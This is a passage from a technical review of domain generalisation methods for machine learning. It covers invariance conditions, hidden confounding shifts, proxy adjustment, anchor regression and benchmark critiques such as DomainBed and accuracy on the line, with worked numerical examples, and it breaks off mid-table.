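
These conditions follow from d-separation, because Y is the middle of a chain when the label affects A but a collider when there is a hidden common cause. Kaur and colleagues also consider X_c ⊥ E, which holds in the first two rows but not under selection. No condition holds in all three cases, so any method that always enforces the same condition will fail on some dataset.

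If the core features are associated with the environment, only conditions that also hold the environment fixed remain valid. In the cow-and-camel example, if cows are more common in country A, this means comparing shape with background within each country, where the two are independent.

Kaur and colleagues built CACM, a method that takes the type of association from the user and enforces the matching condition. They tested it on digits with a misleading colour, digits rotated to new angles, and digits with both changes.

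| Method | Colour | Rotation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 30.9% | 61.9% | 25.2% |
| IRM | 50.0% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| CACM | 70.4% | 62.4% | 54.1% |

CACM did much better when colour was involved, but it also had more information. It needs a record of each nuisance feature and a correct account of how that feature became associated with the label.

In *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024) train one part of a network to extract core features and another to extract nuisance features. They require the two sets of features to be independent given the label within each environment. They prove that this identifies the core features in two common linear causal graphs, if the two parts together capture all the relevant information. The core features cause the label in one graph and are caused by it in the other, and the label affects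 the nuisance features in both.

They also identify a graph in which learning from several environments is unnecessary. Suppose the severity of an illness affects both how long patients stay in hospital and whether they later return. Length of stay then predicts readmission but adds no information once severity is known, so ideal ERM would ignore it. Real networks may still use it, as the Waterbirds results suggest.

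### Choosing the condition from data

Behnam and Wang's method, SaCRL, chooses among the three conditions during training. On synthetic data in which the label caused the features, it chose the right condition in 68% of runs with 500 examples and 95% of runs with 5,000.

They also tested it on Colored MNIST.

| Method | Test accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 27.2% | 11.3 |
| IRM | 21.3% | 13.2 |
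| Risk extrapolation | 24.3% | 12.8 |
| CIRCE, which enforces φ(X) ⊥ E given Y | 10.3% | 0.5 |
| SaCRL | 45.2% | 10.0 |

IRM did worse than ERM here. Behnam and Wang's explanation, that IRM enforces the wrong condition, is doubtful because shape satisfies all three conditions in Colored MNIST, where the digit shapes, the label frequencies and the relation between them are the same in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that methods based on φ(X) ⊥ E | Y could in principle solve the task as well as IRM. CIRCE did worst, even though it enforces the condition that Behnam and Wang consider correct.

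Training and tuning are a more likely explanation. IRM's accuracy on versions of this task was 66.9% in the original paper, 50.0% in the tests by Kaur and colleagues and 21.3% here, where the networks trained on only 5,000 pictures per environment. The differences between ERM, IRM and risk extrapolation are also smaller than the variation between runs. SaCRL was more accurate than all three but still scored below the 50% expected from random guessing, even though Behnam and Wang used test-environment accuracy to set the strength of its penalty.

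On PACS, SaCRL selected Y ⊥ E | φ(X) when photographs or cartoons were the unseen style, and φ(X) ⊥ E | Y when paintings or sketches were. Behnam and Wang take this as a sign that the method responds to the data. But the causal relation between a horse and its label presumably does not depend on which style someone leaves out of training. Their tests rejected all three conditions for every unseen style, so they describe the selected graph only as the closest of the candidates.

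### When nobody recorded the environments

Many datasets are collections of web images with no useful record of where each image came from. Splitting one at random does not create environments, because both halves have the same distribution. In 2021, Elliot Creager and colleagues proposed environment inference, which starts from an ordinary trained classifier and looks for the split of the training data that makes the classifier violate IRM's condition most. IRM then treats the two parts as environments.

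Splitting the pictures by whether an ordinary classifier labels them correctly can work on the coloured digits, where that classifier relies mainly on colour. Pictures with a matching colour go into one group and those with a misleading colour into the other. The relation between colour and label reverses between the groups, while shape is 75% reliable in both, so invariant risk minimisation (IRM) would discard colour and keep shape.

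Like Feature Matching Intervention, this method fails if the first network has not learned the shortcut. If shape predicted the label correctly 90% of the time and the network relied on it, splitting the data by the network's errors would make shape look unstable and colour look stable, so IRM would keep the colour shortcut.

A cleverer way of splitting the data cannot remove the need for such an assumption. Suppose a dataset has two clues, one right 85% of the time and the other 75%, whose errors are independent. The stronger clue could come from the background, and change in a new place, or from the object, and last. The pictures and labels are the same in both cases, so an algorithm that receives nothing else must return the same classifier, which will have kept the wrong clue in one of them. Yong Lin and colleagues proved a general result of this kind in 2022 and suggested using extra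 information, such as the time or place of each picture, to form the environments.

Peters and colleagues show that splitting a single dataset by another variable preserves their guarantee if the label does not influence that variable, directly or indirectly. The hour at which a camera trap took a picture does not meet this condition, because nocturnal animals trigger the camera at night. Splitting by hour would sort the pictures partly by species, and a relation that was stable in the full dataset could then differ between the parts.

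## When the hidden confounder itself changes

A hidden confounding shift is a change in how often each value of a hidden confounder occurs. It can break the stable relation between core features and label that invariance methods look for. In the cow-and-camel example, this shift happens when one country starts to supply a larger share of the pictures, even if no one moves an animal or changes a landscape.

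### A different mix of countries

Suppose the training pictures come half from A and half from B, as before, but A supplies 90% of the pictures the classifier meets later. Each country keeps its own animals and landscapes. Cows now make up 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the animals instead of 50%. The shape detector is still right 75% of the time for both animals, but its output no longer carries the same meaning:

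P(cow | detector outputs "cow") = (0.82 × 0.75) / (0.82 × 0.75 + 0.18 × 0.25) = 0.93

In training this probability was 0.75. When the detector outputs "camel", the probability of a cow has risen from 0.25 to 0.60, so "cow" is the better guess whatever the detector outputs. Someone who knows the new proportions and has only the detector should always answer "cow".

| Rule | Half the pictures from A | 90% from A |
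|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape detector | 75% | 75% |
| Always answer "cow" | 50% | 82% |
| Follow the background | 82% | 82% |
| Best use of shape and background, knowing the mix | 82% | 86.5% |
| Best rule for someone who knows each picture's country | 90% | 90% |

The background rule does better than the shape detector in both columns. It is right 82% of the time within each country, and so for any mix of the two, because A has mostly cows and mostly grass while B has mostly camels and mostly sand. The background indicates the country here, and it fails only if the countries' landscapes change, as they did in the swap that cut its accuracy to 18%. Whether a classifier should use the background depends on whether P(c) or P(d | c) will change.

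One relation, P(shape | animal), stays the same in the new mix, and this offers a way to adapt. If a fraction π of the animals are cows, the detector outputs "cow" for a fraction 0.25 + 0.5π of the pictures. A biologist who runs it on unlabelled pictures from the new mix and sees "cow" 66% of the time can solve for π = 0.82, then use Bayes' rule to correct the probabilities. The background cannot replace the detector in this calculation, because grass was behind 82% of the cows and 18% of the camels in training, but 89% and 50% in the new mix.

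### What a changing confounder does to the data

Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Shift Happens* that hidden confounding shifts explain why ERM often matches or beats methods designed to generalise. If the hidden confounder U affects only whichever of X and Y causes the other, a change in P(U) produces only a covariate shift or a label shift. If U affects both, then P(X), P(Y), P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) can all change together. Only P(X, Y | U) must stay fixed, which doesn't help a learner that never observes U.

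They analyse the consequences using mutual information, I(A; B), which measures how many bits one variable reveals about another. Let φ be the features a model extracts, Ŷ its prediction and E the environment. Then

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½ [ I(Y; E) + I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y) − I(Y; E | φ) ] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

The term before the bracket is the information the features carry about the label within an environment. The bracket contains the shifts between environments in the labels, the features, the features given the label, and the label given the features. The term after the bracket is the information in the features that the prediction does not use. This identity always holds. It shows a risk in methods that require φ ⊥ E, because pushing I(φ; E) to zero can lower the total.

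Reddy and colleagues then argue that the bracket vanishes when U affects both X and Y and one of these causes the other. The formula would reduce to

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ)

and the best strategy would be to learn the relation in each environment as well as possible, without forcing the environments to share one.

This step does not hold in general. The proof compares the sizes of the terms by asking which paths in the graph conditioning opens or blocks, but an open path only makes dependence possible and does not determine its strength. When the label causes the image, for example, the proof needs I(Y; E | φ) to be at least as large as I(Y; E). The cow-and-camel data are a counterexample. With the country as the environment, and shape and background as the features, the values are these:

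| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| I(φ; Y given E), label information within a country | 0.07 |
| I(Y; E), shift in labels | 0.53 |
| I(φ; E), shift in features | 0.57 |
| I(φ; E given Y), shift in features for a given label | 0.21 |
| I(Y; E given φ), shift in labels for given features | 0.17 |
| I(φ; Y), all label information in the features | 0.43 |

The bracket supplies 0.36 of the 0.43 bits. Within a country only the shape is informative, and most of what a classifier can learn from a picture comes from the background revealing the country. A classifier can therefore still gain by inferring the country, as *When Shift Happens* recommends, but the simplified formula leaves out the main reason for this gain.

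Their simulation shows the same thing with numerical data instead of images. Y rises with X inside each environment, but a line fitted to the pooled data slopes downwards because environments with a high average X have a low average Y. IRM, risk extrapolation and group DRO gave similar fits. When the model was also given summary statistics of each environment, such as the mean of X, it recovered the upward slope. Adding a variable that U influences improved the predictions further.

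They also compared methods on real tabular data, which record each person or case as a row of named columns.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar environments | New environments |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | 85.2% | 77.0% |
| Neural network trained with ERM | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 78.4% | 72.3% |
| IRM | 71.2% | 64.9% |
| Risk extrapolation | 59.7% | 63.1% |

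These figures average over five random choices of training settings, which disadvantages methods that need careful tuning. XGBoost was trained on the pooled data, so its lead isn't direct evidence that learning a separate relation in each environment helps. Reddy and colleagues also tried to measure the shifts, and estimated I(Y; E | X) at about 2 for seven of the eight datasets. A yes-or-no label can carry at most 1 bit, so these estimates can't be right as they stand.

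### Do causal predictors generalise better?

Reddy and colleagues were partly trying to explain a finding from *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Nastl and Hardt took 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics, and used published research to sort the columns by their causal relation to the label. For diabetes, they counted education and past smoking as causes and high blood pressure as an effect. They classed obesity and diet as only "arguably causal", because a diagnosis can also change them. The environments in the diabetes task were racial groups, while other tasks divided the data differently.

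In all 16 tasks, models that used every column were the most accurate in both familiar and new environments, within error bars. Their accuracy also often fell less from familiar to new environments, significantly so in seven tasks. Including columns caused by the label, which may be unreliable according to causal theory, improved accuracy in new environments in all five tasks that had them. IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training environments, where they did no better than ordinary models trained on the arguably causal columns.

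This is less damaging to the theory than it sounds, because in seven tasks the models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the more common label. Under the theory, a rule based on all the causes will be stable, but a handful of recorded causes may still predict poorly. Nastl and Hardt agree that their results don't contradict the theory, and conclude that its assumptions rarely hold in such data.

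In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) replied using Nastl and Hardt's own plots of how much each column's relation to the label changed between environments. In three tasks with some of the largest gaps between the two kinds of model, this relation had changed most for many of the supposed causes, including birthplace and race in the income-prediction task, and hardly at all for many columns outside the causal sets. Machlanski and colleagues infer that Nastl and Hardt had misclassified some columns or that unmeasured confounders were present. If so, the experiment compared unstable features with stable ones, and the stable ones performed better.

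This inference doesn't quite follow, because the plots show each column separately, whereas the theory predicts a stable relation only when conditioning on all the causes together. Even if birthplace and education both cause income and there is no hidden confounder, the relation between income and birthplace alone could shift because education differs between states.

Machlanski and colleagues also simulated a case in which the causal model wins:

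y = a · x + s · (b · r) + noise

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. The model using all the features was more accurate when s was also 1 in the test, but the model using only x was more accurate when s was −1. This shows that dropping a feature improves accuracy when its relation to the label reverses. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the equation computes y from r, so on the usual reading r is also a cause of y, with an effect that changes sign.

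The two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that unrecorded causes are common and that a non-causal feature may be stable across the environments of interest.

All of this evidence is tabular, and it would be a mistake to apply its main conclusion to images. Using the causes of the label is not the same as using the core features. In the graph of Ilse and colleagues, a cow's shape is an effect of its being a cow, so Nastl and Hardt's scheme would group it with high blood pressure in diabetics, and a rule restricted to causes of the label would have to ignore the cow's shape. Core features in photographs are also usually much stronger clues than a few columns about someone's education and smoking, so discarding the other features reduces accuracy less.

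The distinction between causal and stable features does carry over to images. Gao and colleagues had already found that keeping an animal's habitat in the picture can help at new camera sites, and the mixed-country example shows why. Nastl and Hardt leave open whether their findings apply to images, and they mention camera-trap pictures as a case where causal methods have looked promising.

### Proxies for the confounder

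If the files recorded each picture's country, backdoor adjustment could use it. When they don't, they may still contain a proxy, a variable that the country influences, such as the language of the caption. *Proxy Methods for Domain Adaptation* (Tsai, Pfohl and colleagues, 2024) shows that a classifier can use proxies to adapt to a shift in a hidden confounder without reconstructing the confounder.

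A simplified calculation shows how that is possible. Suppose 80% of captions from country A and 20% of those from country B are in Spanish. Nobody knows these figures or has thought about countries, but we have two labelled collections with different mixes of the two countries, and a new collection without labels.

| Collection | From A (unknown to the analyst) | Spanish captions | Cows |
|---|---|---|---|
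| Training 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Training 2 | 30% | 38% | 34% |
| New | 90% | 74% | ? |

The share of Spanish captions and the share of cows both change linearly with the share of pictures from A, so they also change linearly with each other. In the training collections, 12 points fewer Spanish captions go with 16 points fewer cows. The new collection has 24 points more Spanish captions than the first, so the same ratio correctly gives 32 points more cows, for a share of 82%.

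Tsai and colleagues handle the much harder version, in which the inputs also matter and the relations can be complicated. Their method needs either several training environments with different distributions of the confounder, as here, or a recorded "concept" variable that mediates the relation between inputs and label. They report better results than methods that reconstruct the confounder.

Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, do reconstruct it. They use a proxy or several training sources to estimate P(z | x), the probability of each value z of the confounder given the input. They then train a mixture of experts, a set of predictors whose outputs the model averages using those probabilities as weights. When the test inputs arrive, they estimate how much commoner each value of the confounder has become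 and adjust the weights:

P_test(z | x) ∝ P_train(z | x) · P_test(z) / P_train(z)

When the detector outputs "cow" and the background is sand, the picture comes from country A with probability 0.21 under the training mix, and the averaged probability of a cow is 0.40. Under the new mix, the probability of country A is multiplied by 0.9/0.5 and that of country B by 0.1/0.5, and the two are then rescaled to sum to 1. The probability of A rises to 0.70 and that of a cow to 0.75, so the classifier's answer changes from "camel" to "cow". This change alone raises its accuracy from 82% to 86.5%.

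The adjustment works only if every value the confounder takes in the new environment also occurred in training. Pictures from a third country with its own animals, for example, would have no suitable expert. Reddy and colleagues point out this limit and also note that the method requires proxies with a fixed set of possible values.

A proxy can also look the same for two different values of the confounder. If that third country also writes its captions in Spanish, the share of Spanish captions no longer determines the share of cows. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* (2026) groups the values that the proxy can't distinguish and gives a condition under which the data still determine a single robust predictor. Roughly, the training environments must mix these groups in enough different ways. The tests included dSprites, a set of simple computer-drawn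 shapes, but with real photographs it is much harder to be sure that a proxy tracks whatever distinguishes one set from another.

### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, offer a compromise between pooling all the data and insisting on strict invariance. The method needs an anchor, a recorded variable that nothing else in the system influences. This can simply be the label of the environment. Take a linear prediction bX and call Y − bX the residual. When the anchor is the environment, the method chooses b to minimise

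(variance of the residual within environments) + γ · (average squared mean residual of an environment)

Setting γ = 1 gives ordinary regression on the pooled data. A larger γ more heavily penalises a rule whose predictions are too high on average in one environment and too low in another.

Suppose there are two equally common environments, E = −1 and E = +1, and a hidden H with mean 0 and variance 1:

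X = E + H, Y = X + H

The true effect of X is 1. The objective is (2 − b)² + γ(1 − b)², which is smallest at b = (2 + γ)/(1 + γ). The table shows the squared error in a new environment where E = m.

| γ | b | Error, m = 1 | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (pooled regression) | 1.5 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 25.25 |
| 9 | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 1.81 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Pooling is best if the new environment resembles the old ones, and the causal coefficient is best if the new environment is very different. Setting γ = 9 gives the best possible rule for a shift three times as large as those in training. Choosing γ therefore means guessing how different the new environment will be.

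In this example H has the same distribution in every environment. If the environment also shifts the confounder, so that H = E + N, where N has mean 0 and variance 1, then b approaches 1.5 as γ grows, instead of the true effect, 1. The coefficient 1.5 is still the better predictor, because its error is 0.25 whatever the value of m, whereas the causal coefficient's error is 1 + m². The stable rule can therefore differ from the causal rule when the hidden confounder shifts.

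*Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) confirms that anchor regression with the environment label as the anchor is not guaranteed to recover the causal coefficients, and gives a configuration in which it misses them even as γ goes to infinity. This matters for estimating the effect of X on Y. For prediction, the more serious limits are that anchor regression's guarantee applies only to linear models and to shifts in directions in which the training environments already differ. It does not cover a new camera that changes the picture in some other way.

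### Bounding the error in a new environment

The training data and the causal graph limit how badly a classifier can do in a new environment, even when they don't determine how well it will do. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) compute that limit in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*. The user supplies a selection diagram showing which mechanisms may change. The method then searches the structural causal models that fit both the diagram and the training data for the one in which the classifier does worst. It represents the unknown equations with neural networks, and uses the same network in every environment for any mechanism that the diagram shows as unchanged.

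In one example of the problem, a label Y depends on ten recorded causes and a hidden confounder. The confounder also affects a feature W, whose noise differs between environments. Another feature, Z, is mostly a copy of Y, and the mechanism that produces Z never changes.

| Rule uses | Error, training 1 | Training 2 | New environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
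| Z only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

In the worst environment the diagram allows, the rule that uses W is wrong about 90% of the time. The rule that uses Z has the best guarantee, although Z causes nothing and the rule doesn't have the lowest training error. The method found this rule by itself once it included a second loop that retrains the classifier on each worst case discovered and then looks for a new one.

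On the coloured digits, with a diagram that lets only the colouring change, the worst-case error was about 95% for ERM, 90% for group DRO and 65% for IRM. Their classifier reached 25%, the same as a network trained on grey digits. As they acknowledge, the comparison is uneven because only their method receives the diagram, and here the diagram almost reveals the answer.

A bound also holds only for the changes its diagram includes. In the cow-and-camel example, if only the mix of countries can change, the background rule has a worst-case error of 18% and the shape detector 25%. If the landscapes can also change, the background rule's worst-case error rises to 90%, while the shape detector's stays at 25%. The training pictures are the same in both cases, so the choice of diagram determines which classifier looks safer.

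### When a few labelled examples are available

Someone setting up a new camera can often label a few of its pictures and use them to test candidate rules instead of trusting a diagram. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) examines when causal knowledge still helps once such labels are available. It studies linear regression with plenty of data from the old environment and a small labelled sample from the new one. The causal knowledge is a list of feature sets that may be invariant, each of which gives one candidate model.

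Their example is loosely about skin cancer. Two features cause Y, and two are symptoms of it. Between the old environment and the new one, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, while the mechanism behind the other symptom stays the same.

| Features used | Expected squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| Causes only | 1 |
| Causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |

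Using everything is best when t is below about 1.2, and using the set with the stable symptom is best above that. Using the causes alone is never best.

The number of labelled examples needed to choose between two candidates is proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference between their errors. For t = 3, the last two rows differ by 0.83, so a few examples may be enough. For t = 1.3, they differ by only 0.02, and the choice takes about 40 times as many. Kostin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reliably choose with fewer examples, apart from constant factors. When Δ is small, a wrong choice adds little error, but causal knowledge also helps little. Causal knowledge helps most when the shift is large, the invariant model predicts well and labelled examples are scarce.

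The procedure first discards candidate models that look clearly worse than a model trained on the new sample alone. It then repeatedly averages the remaining candidates and drops those far from the average. In the simulated example, four labelled cases were too few to remove the unstable models at medium shifts, but eight brought the error much closer to that of the best invariant model. The method therefore needs some labels from the new environment, but it can work with an incomplete causal graph.

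Kostin and colleagues also tried their method on sensor readings from a physical device and on gene activity. The gene data contain so many hidden confounders that the invariance test of Peters and colleagues rejected every set of features, so Kostin and colleagues fell back on all 512 possible sets, which amounts to using no causal knowledge. For images, they used linear models on CLIP features of pictures from the same device, where experimenters control what changes. Researchers using camera traps have neither that control nor a list of candidate features.

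## What the benchmarks measure, and how large pretrained models fare

Researchers usually test a new method on datasets, networks and settings of their own choosing, so a gain of two or three points over ERM may come from better tuning rather than the method. Shared benchmarks should separate these effects, and on the best-known one almost no method clearly beats ERM. Either the methods don't work, or the benchmark seldom contains the kind of change they address.

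### DomainBed

DomainBed is a collection of seven image datasets with a common procedure for comparing methods on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2021) used it to compare 14 methods, including ERM, group DRO, IRM and CORAL. They held out each environment of a dataset in turn, training on the others and testing on the one held out. One dataset contains coloured digits and another rotated digits. PACS, Office-Home and DomainNet mix photographs with drawings and other styles, VLCS combines four older photograph collections, and Terra Incognita contains camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues' study.

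Each method was tried with 20 random choices of training settings per test environment. Running the whole study three times, with fresh random choices each time, meant training 58,000 networks. Except on the digit datasets, every network was a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and then trained with the same random crops, flips and colour changes.

Somebody then has to choose one of the 20 networks, and Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete until it specifies how. They compared three rules:

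- Training-environment validation: choose the network that is most accurate on held-out pictures from the training environments. This assumes that the new environment resembles them.
- Leave-one-out validation: hide each training environment in turn, and choose the settings that do best on the hidden ones. This assumes that all the environments, including the new one, are draws from a common population.
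- Test-environment validation: choose the network that does best on held-out pictures from the test environment. An engineer in the field would not have these pictures, so this rule serves only as a reference.

Under each rule, no method beat ERM's average accuracy by more than one point, and no improvement was statistically significant. On four of the datasets, ERM averaged 81.9%, while the best earlier published result for each dataset gave an average of 81.6%.

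This last comparison is a little unfair to the earlier methods, because some of them used the smaller ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge this and accept that a better implementation of a rival method might beat ERM. They also point out that most of the methods nearly reduce to ERM under some settings, such as a penalty weight of zero. A tie with ERM is therefore easy to achieve and is little evidence of what the penalty does when its weight is above zero.

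The choice of rule matters most for the coloured digits. In the first version of the study, from 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reported these accuracies:

| Rule for choosing the network | Coloured digits, ERM | Coloured digits, IRM | All seven datasets, ERM | All seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Leave one out | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
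| Test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM beat ERM by almost 12 points on the coloured digits when pictures from the test environment guided the choice among runs. IRM's 20 runs must therefore have produced some networks that made little use of colour. Validation pictures from the training environments can't be used to identify those networks when colour predicts the label well there. Averaging over seven datasets shrinks IRM's advantage to 0.3 points, so a reader who looks only at the last two columns would miss the one dataset on which IRM worked as intended.

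ERM's 52% average on the coloured digits also masks differences between environments. It is the mean over three test environments, in which colour matches the label 90%, 80% and 10% of the time. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) reports that ordinary methods fail only in the third, where the link between colour and label is reversed. A network with 73% accuracy in the first two and 10% in the third would average 52%.

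The same paper tested whether adding another training environment would fix the failure. When colour matched the label 70% of the time in the new environment, accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below accuracy in the others. When the match was only 20%, most of the gap closed. The odds argument predicts this. If the environments are equally large, colour matches the label in 80% of the training pictures in the first case and about 63% in the second, while shape matches it in 75% in both. ERM should therefore rely on colour in the first case and shape in the second.

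Later work has mostly confirmed the DomainBed result. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains reported before DomainBed to inconsistent evaluation. It adds that even methods that excel on synthetic tasks still have large gaps in accuracy on WILDS, a set of ten datasets with real changes of hospital, camera or region. Gao and colleagues achieved the biggest improvement on real environments described so far by varying the tissue dyes in Camelyon17. They had to know what differed between the hospitals, and none of the general-purpose methods in DomainBed uses such knowledge.

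Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubts about their own datasets. They point out that someone who needed to classify cartoons would simply label a few. They also thought that in every dataset except the coloured digits, a change of environment alters how pictures look but probably not how they relate to labels. If so, six of the seven datasets may contain few spurious correlations for a causal method to remove.

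### Accuracy on the line

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suggested that accuracy in new environments improves mainly through the same changes that improve accuracy in the training environment. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested this on a much larger scale by training more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks, and plotting each model's accuracy in the training environment against its accuracy in a new one. The points often fell close to a straight line.

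The line appears once both accuracies have been through the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve and so stretches the scale near 0% and 100%:

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(training-environment accuracy) + b

If a is 1 and b is −0.5, a model with 90% accuracy in the training environment gets 78% in the new one, and a model with 95% gets 87%. Both models lose accuracy, but their ranking stays the same.

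The table shows how well a line fitted some of their comparisons. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, so an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Training environment and new environment | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a new test set collected the same way | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet and a new test set collected the same way | 219 | 0.996 |
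| Satellite pictures, and later years in the worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Camera traps and new cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Camera traps and new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Existing theory had not predicted such a regular relationship between the two accuracies. It bounds the difference between them by the distance between the two distributions, so the points could scatter anywhere within a wide band. In the experiments on small photographs, changing a model's size, the length of its training or the number of training pictures moved it only along the line.

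The pattern did not hold on Camelyon17, where models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove this spread, but strong data augmentation reduced it. Adding random noise to small photographs also broke the pattern.

Many researchers took accuracy on the line as evidence that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. They reasoned that a harmful shortcut raises accuracy where the spurious correlation holds and lowers it where the correlation fails. If some models relied on the shortcut more than others, the best models in the training environment should be among the worst in the new one, and the line should slope downwards. But the line slopes upwards on most of the datasets Miller and colleagues examined.

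### What a test has to change

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same pattern. They argue that the line slopes upwards because the test environments lack the change that would make a shortcut harmful, and they call such benchmarks misspecified. Stanford HAI explains that the term covers any benchmark on which models that use every correlation in the training data still do well in the new environment.

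The cow-and-camel pictures illustrate how this can happen. Suppose several networks classify some pictures by the background and the rest by the shape detector, which is right 75% of the time. The networks differ only in how often they use the background. In 82% of the training pictures, the background matches the animal, with cows on grass and camels on sand. The table shows each network's accuracy on the training data and in two possible new environments.

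| Network goes by the background in | Training environment (82% agree) | New environment, 78% agree | New environment, 18% agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pictures | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Half the pictures | 78.5% | 76.5% | 46.5% |
| All pictures | 82% | 78% | 18% |

In the middle environment the correlation is weaker, and the network that relies entirely on the background loses four points of accuracy. It is still the most accurate of the three, so an engineer who used this test to choose a network would choose the one that ignores the animal. Accuracy on the line also holds perfectly. The slope turns negative only when the background agrees with the label less than 75% of the time, because the background then predicts the label less accurately than the shape does.

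An earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, similarly states that, in general, a test is reliable only if the correlation between non-causal features and labels reverses in the new environment or becomes weak enough relative to the noise. A change in appearance alone is not enough, since sketches can differ from photographs in almost every pixel without making any background misleading.

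Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues then audited widely used datasets, including image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. Most showed accuracy on the line and so counted as misspecified. They recommend prioritising the few datasets without it. Stanford HAI also reports advice against averaging results across datasets and against selecting models on tests that differ from the intended use. The DomainBed results for IRM on coloured digits illustrate both points.

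Among the datasets in earlier sections, the reversed environment of Colored MNIST meets the condition by construction. So do the rare groups in Waterbirds, if a researcher reports them separately. For real data, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions such as a pandemic, which can change which patients come to hospital and which equipment doctors use, for reasons unrelated to the previous association between the two.

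I don't think an upward slope is enough to convict a benchmark, though. The argument works in the table because the three networks have the same shape detector. Suppose instead that one network goes by the background in half of all pictures and has a shape detector that is right 70% of the time. Another goes by the background in 30% of pictures, with a detector that is right 90% of the time. When the countries swap backgrounds, their accuracies are these:

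| | Training environment | Backgrounds swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker network | 76% | 44% |
| Stronger network | 88% | 68% |

The stronger network is more accurate in both environments, so the points slope upwards even though the test reverses the correlation and both networks do much worse because of it. Xiao and colleagues found something like this on ImageNet, where more accurate networks were less easily misled by backgrounds. We can use the slope to choose between networks in a given collection, but it depends on how those networks differ, and we can't tell from the slope alone whether they use a shortcut.

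A negative correlation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy can have more than one cause too. Shortcuts can produce it, but *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2025) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can also be enough.

Spawrious, the dataset by Lynch and colleagues, avoids these difficulties by building in the reversal. A text-to-image model generated pictures of four dog breeds on several kinds of background, and the prompt for each picture records both breed and background. In one version, each breed has its own usual background during training, while in the other, a group of breeds shares a group of backgrounds. The test pictures reassign the backgrounds, so a classifier that relies on the background will predict the wrong breed. Alavi's low worst-group accuracies for ERM suggest that this is a hard test for ordinary training.

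Spawrious is less realistic because its shortcut was chosen deliberately. It can test whether a method removes a background correlation of known strength, but not whether such correlations are common in ordinary photographs. The networks tested are also usually pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many dog breeds, so a good score may partly reflect breeds the network had already learned.

### Looking inside the test set

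In a test set from a new camera, the shortcuts learned in training may still work on most pictures, and average accuracy can then hide a smaller group on which they fail. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed OODSelect to look for such a group without knowing what the shortcut is.

The procedure has four steps:

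1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied networks on the same training environments, and record each one's accuracy there.
2. Make a table Z with a row for each network and a column for each picture in the new environment. An entry is 1 if the network labels the picture correctly and 0 if not.
3. Choose how many pictures to select, S, and search for the S pictures on which the networks' accuracies are most negatively correlated with their accuracies in the training environments.
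4. Measure the correlation again, using the same pictures and a set of networks that played no part in the search.

Trying every possible selection would take far too long. The search therefore gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent, with a penalty that keeps their total near S:

minimise over s: corr(a, accuracy on the pictures weighted by s) + λ · (S − Σⱼ sⱼ)²

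Here a lists the networks' probit-transformed accuracies in the training environments, and the second set of accuracies goes through the same transform.

For each image test set, the table shows the largest selection of networks with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. The last column uses rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the networks, so a few extreme ones affect it less.

| New environment | Pictures selected | Share of test set | Correlation, whole test set | Correlation, selection | Rank correlation, selection |
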